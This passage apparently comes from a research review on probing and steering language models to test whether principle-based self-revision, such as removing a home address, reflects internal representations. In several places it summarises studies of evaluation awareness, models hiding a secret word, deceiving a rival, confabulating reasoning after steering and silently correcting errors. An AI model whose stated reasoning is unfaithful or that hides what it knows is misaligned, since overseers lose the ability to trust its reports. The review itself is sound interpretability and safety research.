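One remedy is to vary the possible signals separately. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) does this for probes meant to detect whether a model represents its situation as a test. Researchers usually train such probes on benchmark questions and ordinary chats, which also differ in format. The study crosses the two factors by putting both tests and real requests in rigid and casual formats. According to the summary in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), the standard probes mainly tracked format, but training on the crossed data recovered a genuine signal. For self-revision, a researcher could pair each of two principles, privacy and brevity,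 with each of two drafts, one containing the colleague's home address and the other a shop's address. A probe is detecting the principle if it responds to both drafts under the privacy principle, and the violation if it responds to the home address under either principle.

A second check is to train a classifier on the text alone and see how much the activations add. They add little for toxicity, the property that studies of moral self-correction have measured most. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a toxicity classifier using only counts of words and word pairs had an AUROC of 0.903, while classifiers using activations from two models had AUROCs of 0.926 and 0.952. Much of what a toxicity probe detects is therefore available from the words alone.

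Probes do better than text classifiers when the vocabulary is misleading. *Structured but Silent* (2026) reports a test on 220 requests with deceptive surface cues. Probes correctly identified the kind of capability each request needed 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for word-sequence and sentence-embedding classifiers. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also reports that word statistics did significantly worse than a probe on new data.

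Comparing the probe with a simple text classifier can show that the probe isn't relying on vocabulary, but not that the model has done anything more than process the draft. The draft contains everything that makes it a privacy violation, so a sufficiently capable reader of the text will always match the probe. To test whether the model has done more, researchers need cases where the transcript does not reveal the answer. *Telling FIBS* (2026) builds such cases for deception, for example by using a hint to move a model's answer away from what it believes and filtering out replies that mention the source of the hint.

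A related approach holds the written text constant. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) used models fine-tuned to hide a secret word, such as "moon" or "leaf", and trained probes to identify it. The probes identified the word even when the models' visible text was controlled or off topic. But activations from the same fine-tuned copy of a model could appear in both the training and test data, so the probes may partly have identified the copy rather than the word. To adapt this to self-revision, a researcher could force the same neutral critique, such as "delete the last line", under two different principles and test whether a probe can still tell the principles apart. The researcher would also have to vary each principle's wording, since it remains in the prompt and a probe could detect the words themselves.

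Measuring before the critique can also rule out some leaks. If the principle first appears in the critique instruction, it cannot affect activations at the end of the draft, because later tokens do not affect earlier ones. A probe that detects the violation there cannot be picking up the word "privacy" from the critique. But its success may only show that the model notices exposed addresses in general, regardless of the principle. These activations can sometimes also predict the model's eventual decision, which bears on whether the critique affects that decision.

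Researchers can use paraphrases and new templates to test whether the probe generalizes beyond the sentences it was trained on. They might replace "protect privacy" with "don't reveal where someone lives without their agreement", and test on drafts from a different source. If the score falls sharply, the probe depended on the original wording.

### Control tasks

Even on well-chosen data, a flexible probe can learn arbitrary associations. Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), proposed giving the probe a second task with random labels. In the usual version for grammar, each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The activations supposedly cannot encode these labels, so a probe that learns them does so through its own capacity. They call the difference selectivity:

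selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy on the real task, which is a reason to prefer linear ones.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption about random labels. Its probing method reached 74% on a control task, only about 20 points below its result on the real task, although other tests suggested that the method was relatively selective. The control label depends on the word, so activations that identify the word already provide much of what the probe needs.

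A bigger problem for self-revision is that a control task with random labels does not reveal when a probe relies on words that name the principle. A probe that detects the word "privacy" would do well on the real task and badly on the control, so it would appear highly selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents high selectivity as a sign that activations encode the target property, but this holds only if the data contain no such shortcut.

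However, a control can target a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will help the model when copied into a run where it answers directly. Activations from earlier in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting position. To test for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by about 0.28 AUROC on average in one model and 0.26 in the other. In the address example, the equivalent control would shuffle the violation labels among drafts that share the same principle and critique wording. A probe that beats this control must be using something that varies within those groups.

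### Probes for privacy norms

In the work closest to the running example, *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026) start from the theory that privacy depends on context. For example, a person's address may be fine to give to a courier but not to a stranger. They wrote 500 pairs of scenarios that shared the same person and content but differed in who received the information and on what terms, and probed four models for whether the disclosure was appropriate. Probes trained only on these template scenarios transferred to a separate benchmark, CONFAIDE, with an AUROC of up to 0.84, so the probes probably had not learned only the templates' wording.

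A simpler method used the main axis of difference between the paired scenarios as the "privacy direction." Its AUROC on CONFAIDE was 0.43, slightly worse than guessing, but rose to 0.77 with three axes. Wang and colleagues conclude that no single direction captures privacy norms, but the result shows only that the first axis was the wrong direction. One good direction may still exist, since their trained probe is a logistic regression, which also has a single weight vector. The result also suggests that a cosine score could easily miss a principle that the model encodes.

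They also report that information type, recipient and terms of disclosure occupy separate parts of the activation space. Probes identified which of five values each one had with nearly perfect accuracy. Because the templates state these values in words, a text classifier would probably be as accurate, so the text-only check is more important for this finding than for the transfer result.

Despite the probes' success, one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, disclosed private information in 42.5% of 200 role-play scenarios. The probes used activations from a prompt to judge whether a disclosure is appropriate, while the role-play prompts only instructed the model to respond naturally. The model may therefore represent the right judgement without acting on it, or it may form that judgement only when prompted to. In self-revision, the critique instruction does call for a judgement, so successful probing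 at that stage is weak evidence of what the model encoded when it wrote the draft.

### Probes for ethical frameworks

In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) looked for broader principles. They trained probes in six models of 4 to 72 billion parameters, using five groups of scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, based on duty, consequences, character, justice and common sense. They turned every scenario into a choice between two options. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes reached 95% accuracy on the scenarios about character and 84% on those about consequences.

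To find out whether the models represented good and bad in one general way, Xu and colleagues tested each probe on the other groups. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on duty scored 67% on character, while one trained on common sense scored 51% on justice, which is close to chance. The probes' predictions had high confidence even where they failed. Xu and colleagues interpreted the uneven transfer as evidence of distinct but overlapping representations, arguing that probes relying on surface cues would transfer uniformly. That argument holds only for cues that all five groups share, because probes that rely on phrasing would also transfer unevenly if each group has its own characteristic phrasing.

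Their later checks support this concern. When they rephrased the test scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions correlated only weakly with those for the original wording. They conclude that the probes partly depend on features of the benchmark's templates. Steering along the probe directions changed whether a model preferred option A or B, but did not make its ethical answers more accurate. The probes therefore describe how five datasets differ inside the models, but it is unknown how much of that difference is ethical.

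In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) probe a model as it reasons in writing, which is closer to what happens in a critique. The model works through a moral problem in four steps. After each step, another language model divides 100 points among five ethical frameworks according to how much the step invokes each one. The leading framework changes from one step to the next more than half the time, and only about one in six four-step series keeps the same leading framework throughout. A critique that cites one principle may therefore simplify even the reasoning the model would give if it wrote at greater length.

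The probes predict the division of points from the activation at the end of each step. Huang and colleagues measure error as the divergence between the predicted and actual distributions. At the best layers, the error was 22% lower in Llama-3.3-70B and 17% lower in Qwen2.5-72B than for a baseline that relies on the step's position in the sequence. The best layer was 63 of 81 in Llama and 17 of 81 in Qwen, although many other layers did nearly as well. An estimated steering effect was largest at layers other than the best ones for prediction.

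In this design, the probe could predict the label just by detecting the step's wording. The scoring model assigns points by reading the step, and the probe uses activations from just after the probed model has written it. If the step discusses consequences, both the label and the activations reflect those words. The baseline controls for the step's position but not its vocabulary. Probing the activations before each step begins, or comparing the probe with a text classifier on the same step, would show whether the activations contain information beyond the step's wording.

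### What a positive and a negative result allow

A researcher may conclude that the model's activations encode a privacy violation at a given layer and token if the probe there distinguishes home addresses from shop addresses under either principle, beats a text classifier, and works on paraphrases and new sources. These results don't show whether the revision depends on that encoding, because in some cases models encode a constraint but answer as though it were absent.

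Even when a model uses a concept, a probe for that concept may rely on features that have little effect on the model's output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) split the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into many smaller features to study a truthfulness probe. The features that mattered most to the probe overlapped by about 12% with those that mattered most to the model's answers. Removing the shared features flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for the same number of features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. High accuracy on the privacy draft would not show which kind of feature the probe had found, or whether a different principle would activate it equally.

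A failed probe is harder to interpret, because its training data may have caused the failure. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studies models that answer truthfully to an ally but not to a rival. A probe trained only on conversations with the ally, where the model's answer is also the true answer, failed on conversations with the rival. A linear probe trained on both recovered the truth perfectly. Similarly, if the model deletes every private detail in the training examples, a probe cannot learn to separate "this violates privacy" from "this will be deleted". It may then fail on a draft where the model notices that an address violates privacy but keeps it.

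A probe's target can also be too demanding. In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026), the best model's activations explained only 26% of the variation in ten-part profiles of how people categorise moral situations. This is compatible with the high accuracies reported elsewhere, because predicting a graded profile is much harder than telling a moral sentence from a neutral one. Disagreement among people may also limit how well any probe could do.

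A negative result is stronger evidence when the same probe succeeds under similar conditions. If the probe detects the violation when someone asks the model directly whether the draft exposes a person, but not at any layer or token during the critique and revision, the model probably did not form that judgement in the same way while revising. It could still encode the violation in a form that a linear probe cannot recover. If researchers could rule that out too, they could reject the privacy explanation without any intervention, because a revision cannot depend on information that the activations do not contain.

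## Whether the written critique contributes to the revision

Even if the model's activations encode a privacy violation while it revises a draft containing an address, the critique may not have contributed to the revision. The model may have chosen to remove the address before it wrote the critique, or it may remove the address even though the critique never mentions it.

Most of the evidence on both possibilities comes from models that write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A chain of thought is like a critique in that the model writes it first, then takes it as input when writing the answer or revision. But a critique follows a finished draft that already contains the address, so the model has more information when it starts a critique than when it starts a chain of thought.

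### Decisions that probes can read before the reasoning

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied a model's simple choice between calling a software tool, such as a weather service, and replying in text. They trained probes on the activations of two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, just before the first word of reasoning. On two benchmarks, the probes predicted the eventual choice with an AUROC above 0.90 for both models (0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect). These early predictions agreed with predictions made at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

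To find out whether the signal affects the choice, they steered the models with the difference between the average activations before tool calls and before text replies. At the strongest settings, this flipped 11–79% of decisions, depending on the model, benchmark and direction (their abstract gives 7–79%). Steering with a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none.

When steering flipped a model's decision, its reasoning often changed to fit the new decision. In one example, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B replies that it cannot play music. With steering towards a tool call, it reasons that the user must want this function and sets the volume to 100. On one benchmark, two judge models agreed on how to classify 58 of Qwen3-4B's flips towards a tool call. In 53 of them, the reasoning contained invented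 facts, default values or user intentions that supported the call.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, ran similar tests on five chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. On the one of their four tasks that resembles applying a principle, judging whether a social interaction is acceptable, probes at the last token before the reasoning predicted the verdict with an AUROC of at least 0.99. Writing out the reasoning changed accuracy on this task by less than three percentage points in every model. On logical deduction, where reasoning raised one model's accuracy from 65% to 90%, the AUROC was only 0.69 to 0.88. Probes therefore predict the answer best when the model has little to work out. Spotting a home address in a short friendly reply is probably that kind of task, which fits Bai and colleagues' finding that their large models revised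 about as well without a critique.

Steering along the probe direction flipped answers more often than steering along orthogonal vectors of the same length. When the new answer was wrong, the reasoning sometimes supported it with a false premise, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation. In other cases, which they call non-entailment, the premises were true but the answer did not follow from them. Non-entailment is better evidence that steering can bypass the written reasoning, because that reasoning does not support the new answer.

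Neither experiment isolates the effect of the model's state before it reasons. Both teams took their vectors from that state but added them throughout generation, so the steering could also have acted on the written reasoning or directly on the answer. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer begins. They also had little success steering the one reasoning model they tried. Esakkiraja and colleagues found that steering Qwen3-4B towards a tool call on one benchmark flipped 62% of decisions when the model reasoned first and 29% when it did not. Some of the effect may therefore have passed through the written reasoning, although the vector also acts on more tokens when the text is longer.

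Refusal is closer to the decisions a model makes under a safety principle. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested four reasoning models on harmful and harmless requests. Probes on the first token of the reasoning predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with an AUROC of 0.84–0.95. A text classifier that used only the first word the model generated was close to chance. A classifier that used the whole request might have done much better, so it is unclear how much the probes detected a decision rather than the kind of request.

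Ri and colleagues also cut the reasoning off at several points and sampled eight final responses from each. They measured disagreement among the responses as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share that refuse. This is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly. After the first 20% of the reasoning, the average disagreement was already below 0.2. In 15–34% of runs, depending on the model, the reasoning switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, but 71–92% of these switches had no significant effect on the response. Those that did nearly always moved the response in the direction the text suggested. The study did not cover privacy, and a refusal is a cruder outcome than removing one line from a draft.

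### When the written reasoning makes a difference

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025, revised 2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, gave four reasoning models 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, sampled five chains of thought for each prompt, and sampled five responses from each chain. An automatic evaluator scored each response's compliance from 0 to 1. In all four models, scores for the same prompt varied much less among responses that shared a chain than among responses from different chains, which indicates that the reasoning affected how far the models complied. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation among responses from the same chain was 0.003.

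A finished chain often contains the verdict, so some of this reduction is unsurprising. To find where in the chain the outcome was decided, Yamaguchi and colleagues selected prompts for which different chains led to different outcomes. They then cut the chains after each sentence and had the model write the rest ten times. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence often determined the outcome. On one prompt, the average compliance score was 0.98 when the reasoning began with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", and 0 when it began by noting that someone was asking how to do so. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually.

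These results are compatible with the early probes. Before the first word of reasoning, a model's activations depend only on the prompt, so they are the same in all 25 runs. If some runs refuse and others comply, the difference must come from the words the model sampled afterwards. A probe can still do well across prompts by separating requests that the model usually refuses from those it usually answers. Ri and colleagues found little disagreement after the first 20% of the reasoning, but that portion also includes the opening sentence. The outcome is predictable from the start for many requests, but a few early words can decide it when the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers the same request.

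Ri and colleagues' tests of safety techniques confirm that text in the reasoning can change the outcome. Inserting safety reminders while Olmo-3-7B-Think was reasoning reduced its compliance with harmful requests from 71% to 33%, but also raised its refusals of harmless ones from 21% to 45%. The reminders worked mostly by making the model more cautious in general, and a critique that mentions privacy could do the same.

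In at least one task, a probe can barely predict the model's decision before the model reasons. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, had Qwen3-8B follow a group conversation and decide whether to speak or stay silent. Before the reasoning, a probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 of a classifier that used only the conversation's text. After the reasoning, a probe reached 0.976, but this is weaker evidence because, as they warn, a probe at that point may simply recover what the model has just written. When they fine-tuned the same model to decide without reasoning, a probe at the prompt reached 0.997, so the method can detect an early decision when there is one.

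They also tested whether the content of the reasoning matters. Cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, and replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Without its usual reasoning, this model speaks up almost every time, so disrupting the format changes decisions whatever the reasoning contained. Compared with filler, the first half of the real reasoning moved decisions back towards the original ones, a modest but statistically reliable effect of content. Similarly, a researcher who deletes a critique and finds that the address stays in the revision can't tell whether the lost content or the disrupted format is responsible, and should compare the result with a neutral text of equal length.

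Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence at which a model settles on its answer. They cut the reasoning after each sentence i, made the model answer at once, and recorded its confidence pᵢ. The commitment boundary i* is the sentence that raises confidence most:

i* = the i that maximises pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

In gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer tended to appear abruptly. The boundary came 43–68% of the way through this model's reasoning, but often only 13–23% through a Gemma model's. In the remaining text, the models often questioned or rechecked the answer without changing it.

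Scalena and colleagues then altered 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. Altering numbers after the boundary left the answer intact in 95% of cases, compared with 61% for numbers before it. This somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because the model still had the correct early reasoning when they altered the later part, but had only the altered text when they altered the earlier part. They also excluded problems that the model solved without reasoning, so their results cannot show how often the answer is fixed before the reasoning starts.

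Giving one model's text to another separates the effect of the text from the effect of the writer's activations. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, did this on addition problems with versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct from three successive training stages. Each version answered after receiving reasoning written by each of the three. All three were more accurate with the final version's reasoning than with that of the earlier two, and they performed about equally well when given the same text, so the advantage came from the text. A comparable test for self-revision would insert a critique written under the privacy principle into a run whose prompt contains a different principle.

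### Why a readable answer is not yet a decision

Just before a model writes the name of a candidate answer, its activations must contain whatever it needs to produce that name. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) argue in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that a probe for the final answer can detect this preparation rather than a decision. To separate the two, they trained one probe to predict the next candidate the reasoning would mention, and another of the same design to predict the final answer.

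Their main test used puzzles with several candidate answers, and positions just before the reasoning first mentioned a wrong candidate. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next mention was right 96.6% of the time, against a chance rate of 23.4%. From the same activations, the probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% by chance. Subtracting chance from each gives the gap between them:

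(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) ≈ 0.70

The final answer became readable only just before the model wrote it. The probe's accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion and 86% one token before.

The result does not hold everywhere. In Qwen3-8B, on multiple-choice questions and with a different kind of probe, Han and colleagues found that the final answer was much more readable than the next mention. The probe beat its baseline by 63 percentage points for the final answer and 23 for the next mention, and it could predict the answer before the reasoning had mentioned any option. When the model was going to answer wrongly, the probe usually predicted that wrong answer, so it was not just working out the correct one. Han and colleagues do not conclude that the model has committed to an answer at that point, because the answer may still change.

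In Cox and colleagues' experiments, the models' early answers on a task about spotting anachronisms were defaults that often changed when the text contradicted them. Early probes predicted the answers almost perfectly, and replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis rarely changed them. But replacing it with misleading reasoning flipped more than half the answers in every model.

Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, reports something similar for the question Li and colleagues used, about whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Jo used a second language model, trained to answer questions about activations, to examine 22 runs of Qwen3-8B just before it committed to an answer. The second model's reading was "walk" in 10 of the 16 runs that ended in "walk", but also in 5 of the 6 that ended in "drive", the correct answer. On unrelated texts, it was "walk" only 17% of the time. The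 readings would have predicted the correct runs poorly, though the sample is tiny and the readings depended heavily on how Jo phrased the question.

To show that a readable state is a decision, researchers must change that state and see whether the final answer changes. Han and colleagues' attempts were inconclusive. They first checked their steering method at the point where the model writes its answer, and it changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusion from it. They also replaced the activation just before one candidate's name with the activation just before another's. This changed which candidate the model mentioned next in 70% of cases, but it changed the final answer in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% when they changed nothing. Dalton had a similar difficulty with addition. Probes could detect whether a column received a carried digit, but in 64 pairs of problems, copying activations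 from a problem with the opposite carry never produced the sum that the opposite carry should have given.

Han and colleagues call for researchers to first check an intervention on a case where it should work, and to decide in advance how large an effect would be meaningful. Researchers would then report its effects on the next mention and on the final answer together. Han and colleagues also want the same models, tasks and probes compared in matched conditions, because their two contrasting results differ in all of these. Further tests would include more runs that end in wrong answers, and baselines that account for the order in which models tend to discuss options. Order could matter even more in critiques. If a model routinely names the principle, quotes the offending passage and then proposes a cut, a probe could predict the next item from its place in the sequence.

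### Corrections that no critique mentions

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, studied errors that a model corrects without comment. They had GPT-5 write reasoning with an arithmetic mistake, such as 3 + 4 = 6, for school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark and harder problems from MATH500. They placed this text at the start of a reasoning model's chain of thought and let the model continue. In one example, the model's reasoning carried the mistake through and concluded with $20, but the model then gave the correct final answer, $18.

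Hidden correction, where the final answer is correct but the reasoning still contains the error, was the usual outcome in three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. It occurred in 55–78% of GSM8K cases and 41–59% of MATH500 cases. These models corrected the error within their reasoning in fewer than 6% of GSM8K cases. Qwen3-4B more often corrected itself openly, in 43% of GSM8K cases and 82% of MATH500 cases, and made hidden corrections in another 20% and 11%.

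Phan and colleagues tested two simpler explanations, and hidden correction persisted in every test. The models might have memorised the answers, since both benchmarks are public, so the researchers wrote new problems in the style of GSM8K and did not publish them. The models might also have ignored the faulty reasoning and solved the problem again in the final answer. To test this, the researchers hid the question, so that the model had only the faulty reasoning to work from. In a separate test, they made the final answer begin with "Based on my thinking above".

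Hiding the question is the stronger control, although reasoning that restates the problem could still give the model enough to solve it again. The required opening phrase is weak evidence because a model can write those words and then recalculate in the final answer, where reasoning models often write out several steps. The experiments show that the model can correct an error without announcing it, but the correction may still involve written work.

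Phan and colleagues looked for an internal counterpart by comparing two kinds of run on 1,000 GSM8K questions. The final answer was correct in both kinds, but in one the reasoning contained an injected error. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each final answer, then subtracted the mean for runs with correct reasoning from the mean for runs with faulty reasoning to get the critique vector.

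Probes separated the two kinds of run almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.996 on both benchmarks. The researchers also multiplied the vector by the matrix that turns activations into token scores, to see which tokens scored highest. In Qwen3-4B, these included "wrongly", "Nope" and "Actually". In the 32-billion-parameter model, they included "Wait", "however" and Chinese words for "but".

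Steering with the vector changed how well the models detected errors in other reasoning. On ProcessBench, a set of worked mathematics solutions, adding the vector raised the detection of faulty steps by about 5% in all four models, and subtracting it lowered detection. On BIG-Bench Mistake, which covers several kinds of logical reasoning, adding it raised Qwen3-4B's detection rate from 52% to 56%. In a few settings, the models also flagged correct solutions as wrong more often.

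The effect on recovery from injected errors was larger. On GSM8K problems, Qwen3-4B gave the right answer 77% of the time without steering, nearly 90% with the vector added and just over 50% with it subtracted. Adding the vector also helped when the researchers prolonged the reasoning by inserting the word "Wait". On benchmarks without injected errors, the gains were small. On AIME24, a 30-problem competition set, the largest model went from 63.3% to 66.7%, or one more problem solved.

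The vector's meaning is less certain than its name suggests. It comes from comparing faulty reasoning with correct reasoning, so it includes anything that differs when the context contains a mistake, whether or not the model acts on that mistake. Phan and colleagues report that activations also differ between runs that recover from the error and runs that do not, which supports their interpretation. A vector built from that second comparison would more closely represent the correction itself. The words the existing vector promotes and its effect on error detection fit a general signal that something is wrong, which would not specify which rule the text had broken.

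All of this evidence concerns arithmetic, not principles. A model can check a sum by recalculating it, but disclosing a home address may be wrong even if the address is accurate. The errors were also injected rather than made by the model. When the models made their own mistakes on the original problems, at most about 11% of the wrong conclusions in the reasoning were followed by a correct final answer. In self-revision the model works on its own draft, so the high rates for injected errors may not carry over.

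### Which activations to read in the address example, and when

In the address example, what we can infer from an activation reading depends on the text the model has already processed. The table assumes that the privacy principle first appears in the instruction to write a critique.

| Where to read the activations | What the reading could show |
|---|---|
| Last token of the draft | Whether the model already encodes the exposed address, before any principle |
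| Last token of the critique instruction | Whether the removal is predictable once the model has read the principle |
| Just before the critique mentions the address | Whether the probe detects the coming removal or only the coming word |
| Last token of the revision instruction | How much the prediction has changed since the critique |
| After "You can reach her" in the revision | Which continuation the model is about to write |

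To test whether the model decides on the revision before writing the critique, a researcher would train a probe on activations at the end of the critique instruction to predict whether the finished revision omits the address. The training drafts must include some with addresses that the model keeps, such as a shop's. The probe should also predict the omission better than a text classifier given the request, draft and principle. Even an accurate probe would show only that the removal was predictable before the critique was written.

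The next step is to vary the critique while keeping the draft and principle fixed. Suppose the researcher samples many critiques and many revisions from each. Let r be the share of revisions from one critique that remove the address, and R the average of r over all critiques. The variation in outcomes then splits into two parts:

R(1 − R) = average of r(1 − r) + variance of r

The first part is variation among revisions that follow the same critique, and the second is variation between critiques. As an invented example, suppose that three critiques in five always lead to removal and the other two never do. Then R is 0.6 and the total variation is 0.24, all of it between critiques. If every critique instead led to removal 60% of the time, all of the variation would be within critiques, and it would make no difference which critique the model had written. The researcher needs many revisions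 per critique, because with five, chance alone could make up to a fifth of the variation appear to lie between critiques.

This method fails if the model removes the address every time, which is quite likely in such an easy case. The outcome would then not vary, either because the model had decided early or because every critique said much the same thing. The researcher would have to change the critique deliberately. One option is to cut it off after each sentence and ask for the revision immediately, as Scalena and colleagues do with reasoning. Another is to replace it with neutral text of equal length, or with a critique that argues for keeping the address. If the model removes the address in all of these cases, the original critique was not needed. If the model keeps the address after reading the contrary critique, it had at most a default that the text could override.

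An early decision would be evidence that the written critique didn't contribute to the revision, but the principle still might have. The model has read the principle by the end of the critique instruction, so the principle may have prompted the decision without the written critique. The researcher can check this by repeating the probe measurement with a brevity principle in place of the privacy principle. If the probe predicts removal equally strongly under both, or already does so at the end of the draft, before the model has read either principle, the privacy principle probably added little.

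Testing for a hidden correction requires a critique that misses the problem. The researcher could insert one that covers only the draft's tone and see whether the revision still drops the address. Some runs may drop it and others keep it, even with the same critique. For the same draft, the runs' activations are identical just before the revision begins, so comparing them there would not help. The researcher would have to compare different drafts at that position, or compare runs partway through the revision, before the line where the address would appear. By then the runs contain different words, so the researcher must also check that the probe predicts the outcome better than a classifier given only the partial revision.

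## Steering: whether a principle-related direction can produce the revision

Steering tests whether adding a privacy direction is sufficient to make the model remove the colleague's address when the prompt contains no principle. The closest experiments so far concern toxicity, moral judgement, reflection and factual errors rather than critiques that cite a principle.

### Building and adding a steering vector

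To build a privacy vector by subtracting average activations, as described earlier, a researcher might collect 200 drafts containing personal details and ask the model to revise each one twice, once under a privacy principle and once under a brevity principle. With activations read at one layer and one place, such as the last token before the revision begins, the vector is:

v = mean activation under privacy − mean activation under brevity

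The drafts' topics and lengths mostly cancel, because both averages cover the same drafts, but the word "privacy" still contributes to v.

Researchers differ on where to read the activations. Lee and colleagues average over all the tokens of each text, while Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, use only the last token. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) reports that activations from different sources give vectors with substantially different effects, even when the rest of the procedure stays the same.

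The next step is scaling. Activations vary greatly in length between models and layers, so a vector that overwhelms one layer may be negligible in another. Lee and colleagues therefore reduce v to length one and multiply it by r, the median length of the activations at that layer:

x → x + α r v / |v|

With α = 0.1, the added vector is a tenth as long as a typical activation. A negative α reverses its direction. They add the vector at every token of the prompt, while other researchers add it at a single token or at each new token the model generates.

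Some of the effect may come from any disturbance to the model, so the usual control is a random vector of the same length as v. Another control is v with its coordinates shuffled, which keeps its length and the same set of values but changes its direction. The neutral request for a more concise version, mentioned earlier, is a third. To test whether the effect is specific to one principle, a researcher also needs vectors for related principles.

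### The shift that a revision prompt induces

Lee and colleagues applied this method to moral self-correction in six small models. In two of their four tasks, the model completes a sentence fragment and then revises the completion over four rounds to make it less or more toxic. In the other two, it writes an action for a character in a short situation and revises it once so that the action observes or violates a social norm. Each task has 500 test prompts. The toxicity score is the average of two classifiers' scores. The moral score is the probability that the action observes the norm, as estimated by a third classifier that is right 82–85% of the time.

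The table gives the scores for the draft and the first revision, under the more explicit of two versions of each instruction.

| Model | Toxicity, detoxify | Toxicity, toxify | Moral score, moralize | Moral score, immoralize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-2.6B-Exp | 0.633 → 0.364 | 0.025 → 0.877 | 0.850 → 0.987 | 0.863 → 0.024 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.268 → 0.072 | 0.022 → 0.729 | 0.923 → 0.991 | 0.909 → 0.010 |
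| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.650 → 0.244 | 0.035 → 0.840 | 0.887 → 0.997 | 0.886 → 0.026 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.573 → 0.191 | 0.017 → 0.778 | 0.867 → 0.989 | 0.877 → 0.086 |
| Zephyr-7B-alpha | 0.222 → 0.062 | 0.024 → 0.711 | 0.854 → 0.989 | 0.851 → 0.046 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 0.238 → 0.105 | 0.018 → 0.601 | 0.856 → 0.994 | 0.869 → 0.030 |

Later rounds added little. The explicit toxifying instruction includes a sentence requiring hate speech, personal attacks or profanity, and without that sentence toxicity rose by only 0.07–0.21. The weaker immoralizing instruction still lowered the moral score by 0.72–0.87, almost as much as the explicit one. Lee and colleagues' claim that weakening a negative instruction eliminates its impact is therefore at most true of toxicity.

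To see what a revision prompt does inside the model, they define the prompt-induced shift:

shift = mean activation over the revision's tokens − mean activation over the draft's tokens

They then compared the shift at the last layer with steering vectors for toxicity and morality. They built the toxicity vector from the 8,000 prompts described earlier and the morality vector from 512 pairs of moral and immoral actions in the same situation. Both vectors point towards the benign side. At nearly all layers, the cosine similarity was positive for instructions to detoxify or moralize and negative for instructions to do the opposite. Random and shuffled vectors gave similarities of about 0.001. The request for a more concise version gave smaller similarities than the moral instructions did. The pattern held when they built the toxicity vector from Jigsaw, a set of online comments, and the morality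 vector from the ETHICS benchmark.

Finally, they averaged the shift over 200 other prompts and added it while the model wrote a first answer, with no revision instruction in the prompt. At the best layer and strength, this reduced toxicity more than the explicit detoxifying prompt did in all six models, and increased toxicity more than the explicit toxifying prompt did in five. The shift was also better than the ordinary steering vector at immoralizing in five models, although neither kind of vector was better in every comparison. They conclude that this kind of steering is "the mechanistic driver" of moral self-correction.

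### Whether the shift drives the revision

The way Lee and colleagues measured the shift makes the alignment almost automatic. When a detoxifying prompt works, the shift is an average over less toxic text minus an average over more toxic text, and the toxicity vector is the same kind of difference. Any process that replaces toxic text with inoffensive text should produce aligned vectors, including a person editing the draft by hand. The separate corpora show that the similarity isn't specific to one dataset, but their vectors also compare benign text with offensive text. The neutral instruction doesn't show whether the shift causes the wording or reflects it. A shorter version of a toxic sentence is usually still toxic, so we would expect a small similarity in either case.

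In the address example, the shift would partly reflect the missing street name and house number, regardless of why the model dropped them. A researcher could check for this by pasting the revision after a neutral instruction and calculating the shift again. If the shift barely changed, it would reflect the revision's content rather than the model's reason for writing it. It would also help to read the activations at the last token of the revision instruction, before the model has written any of the revision, though those activations may reflect the instruction's wording.

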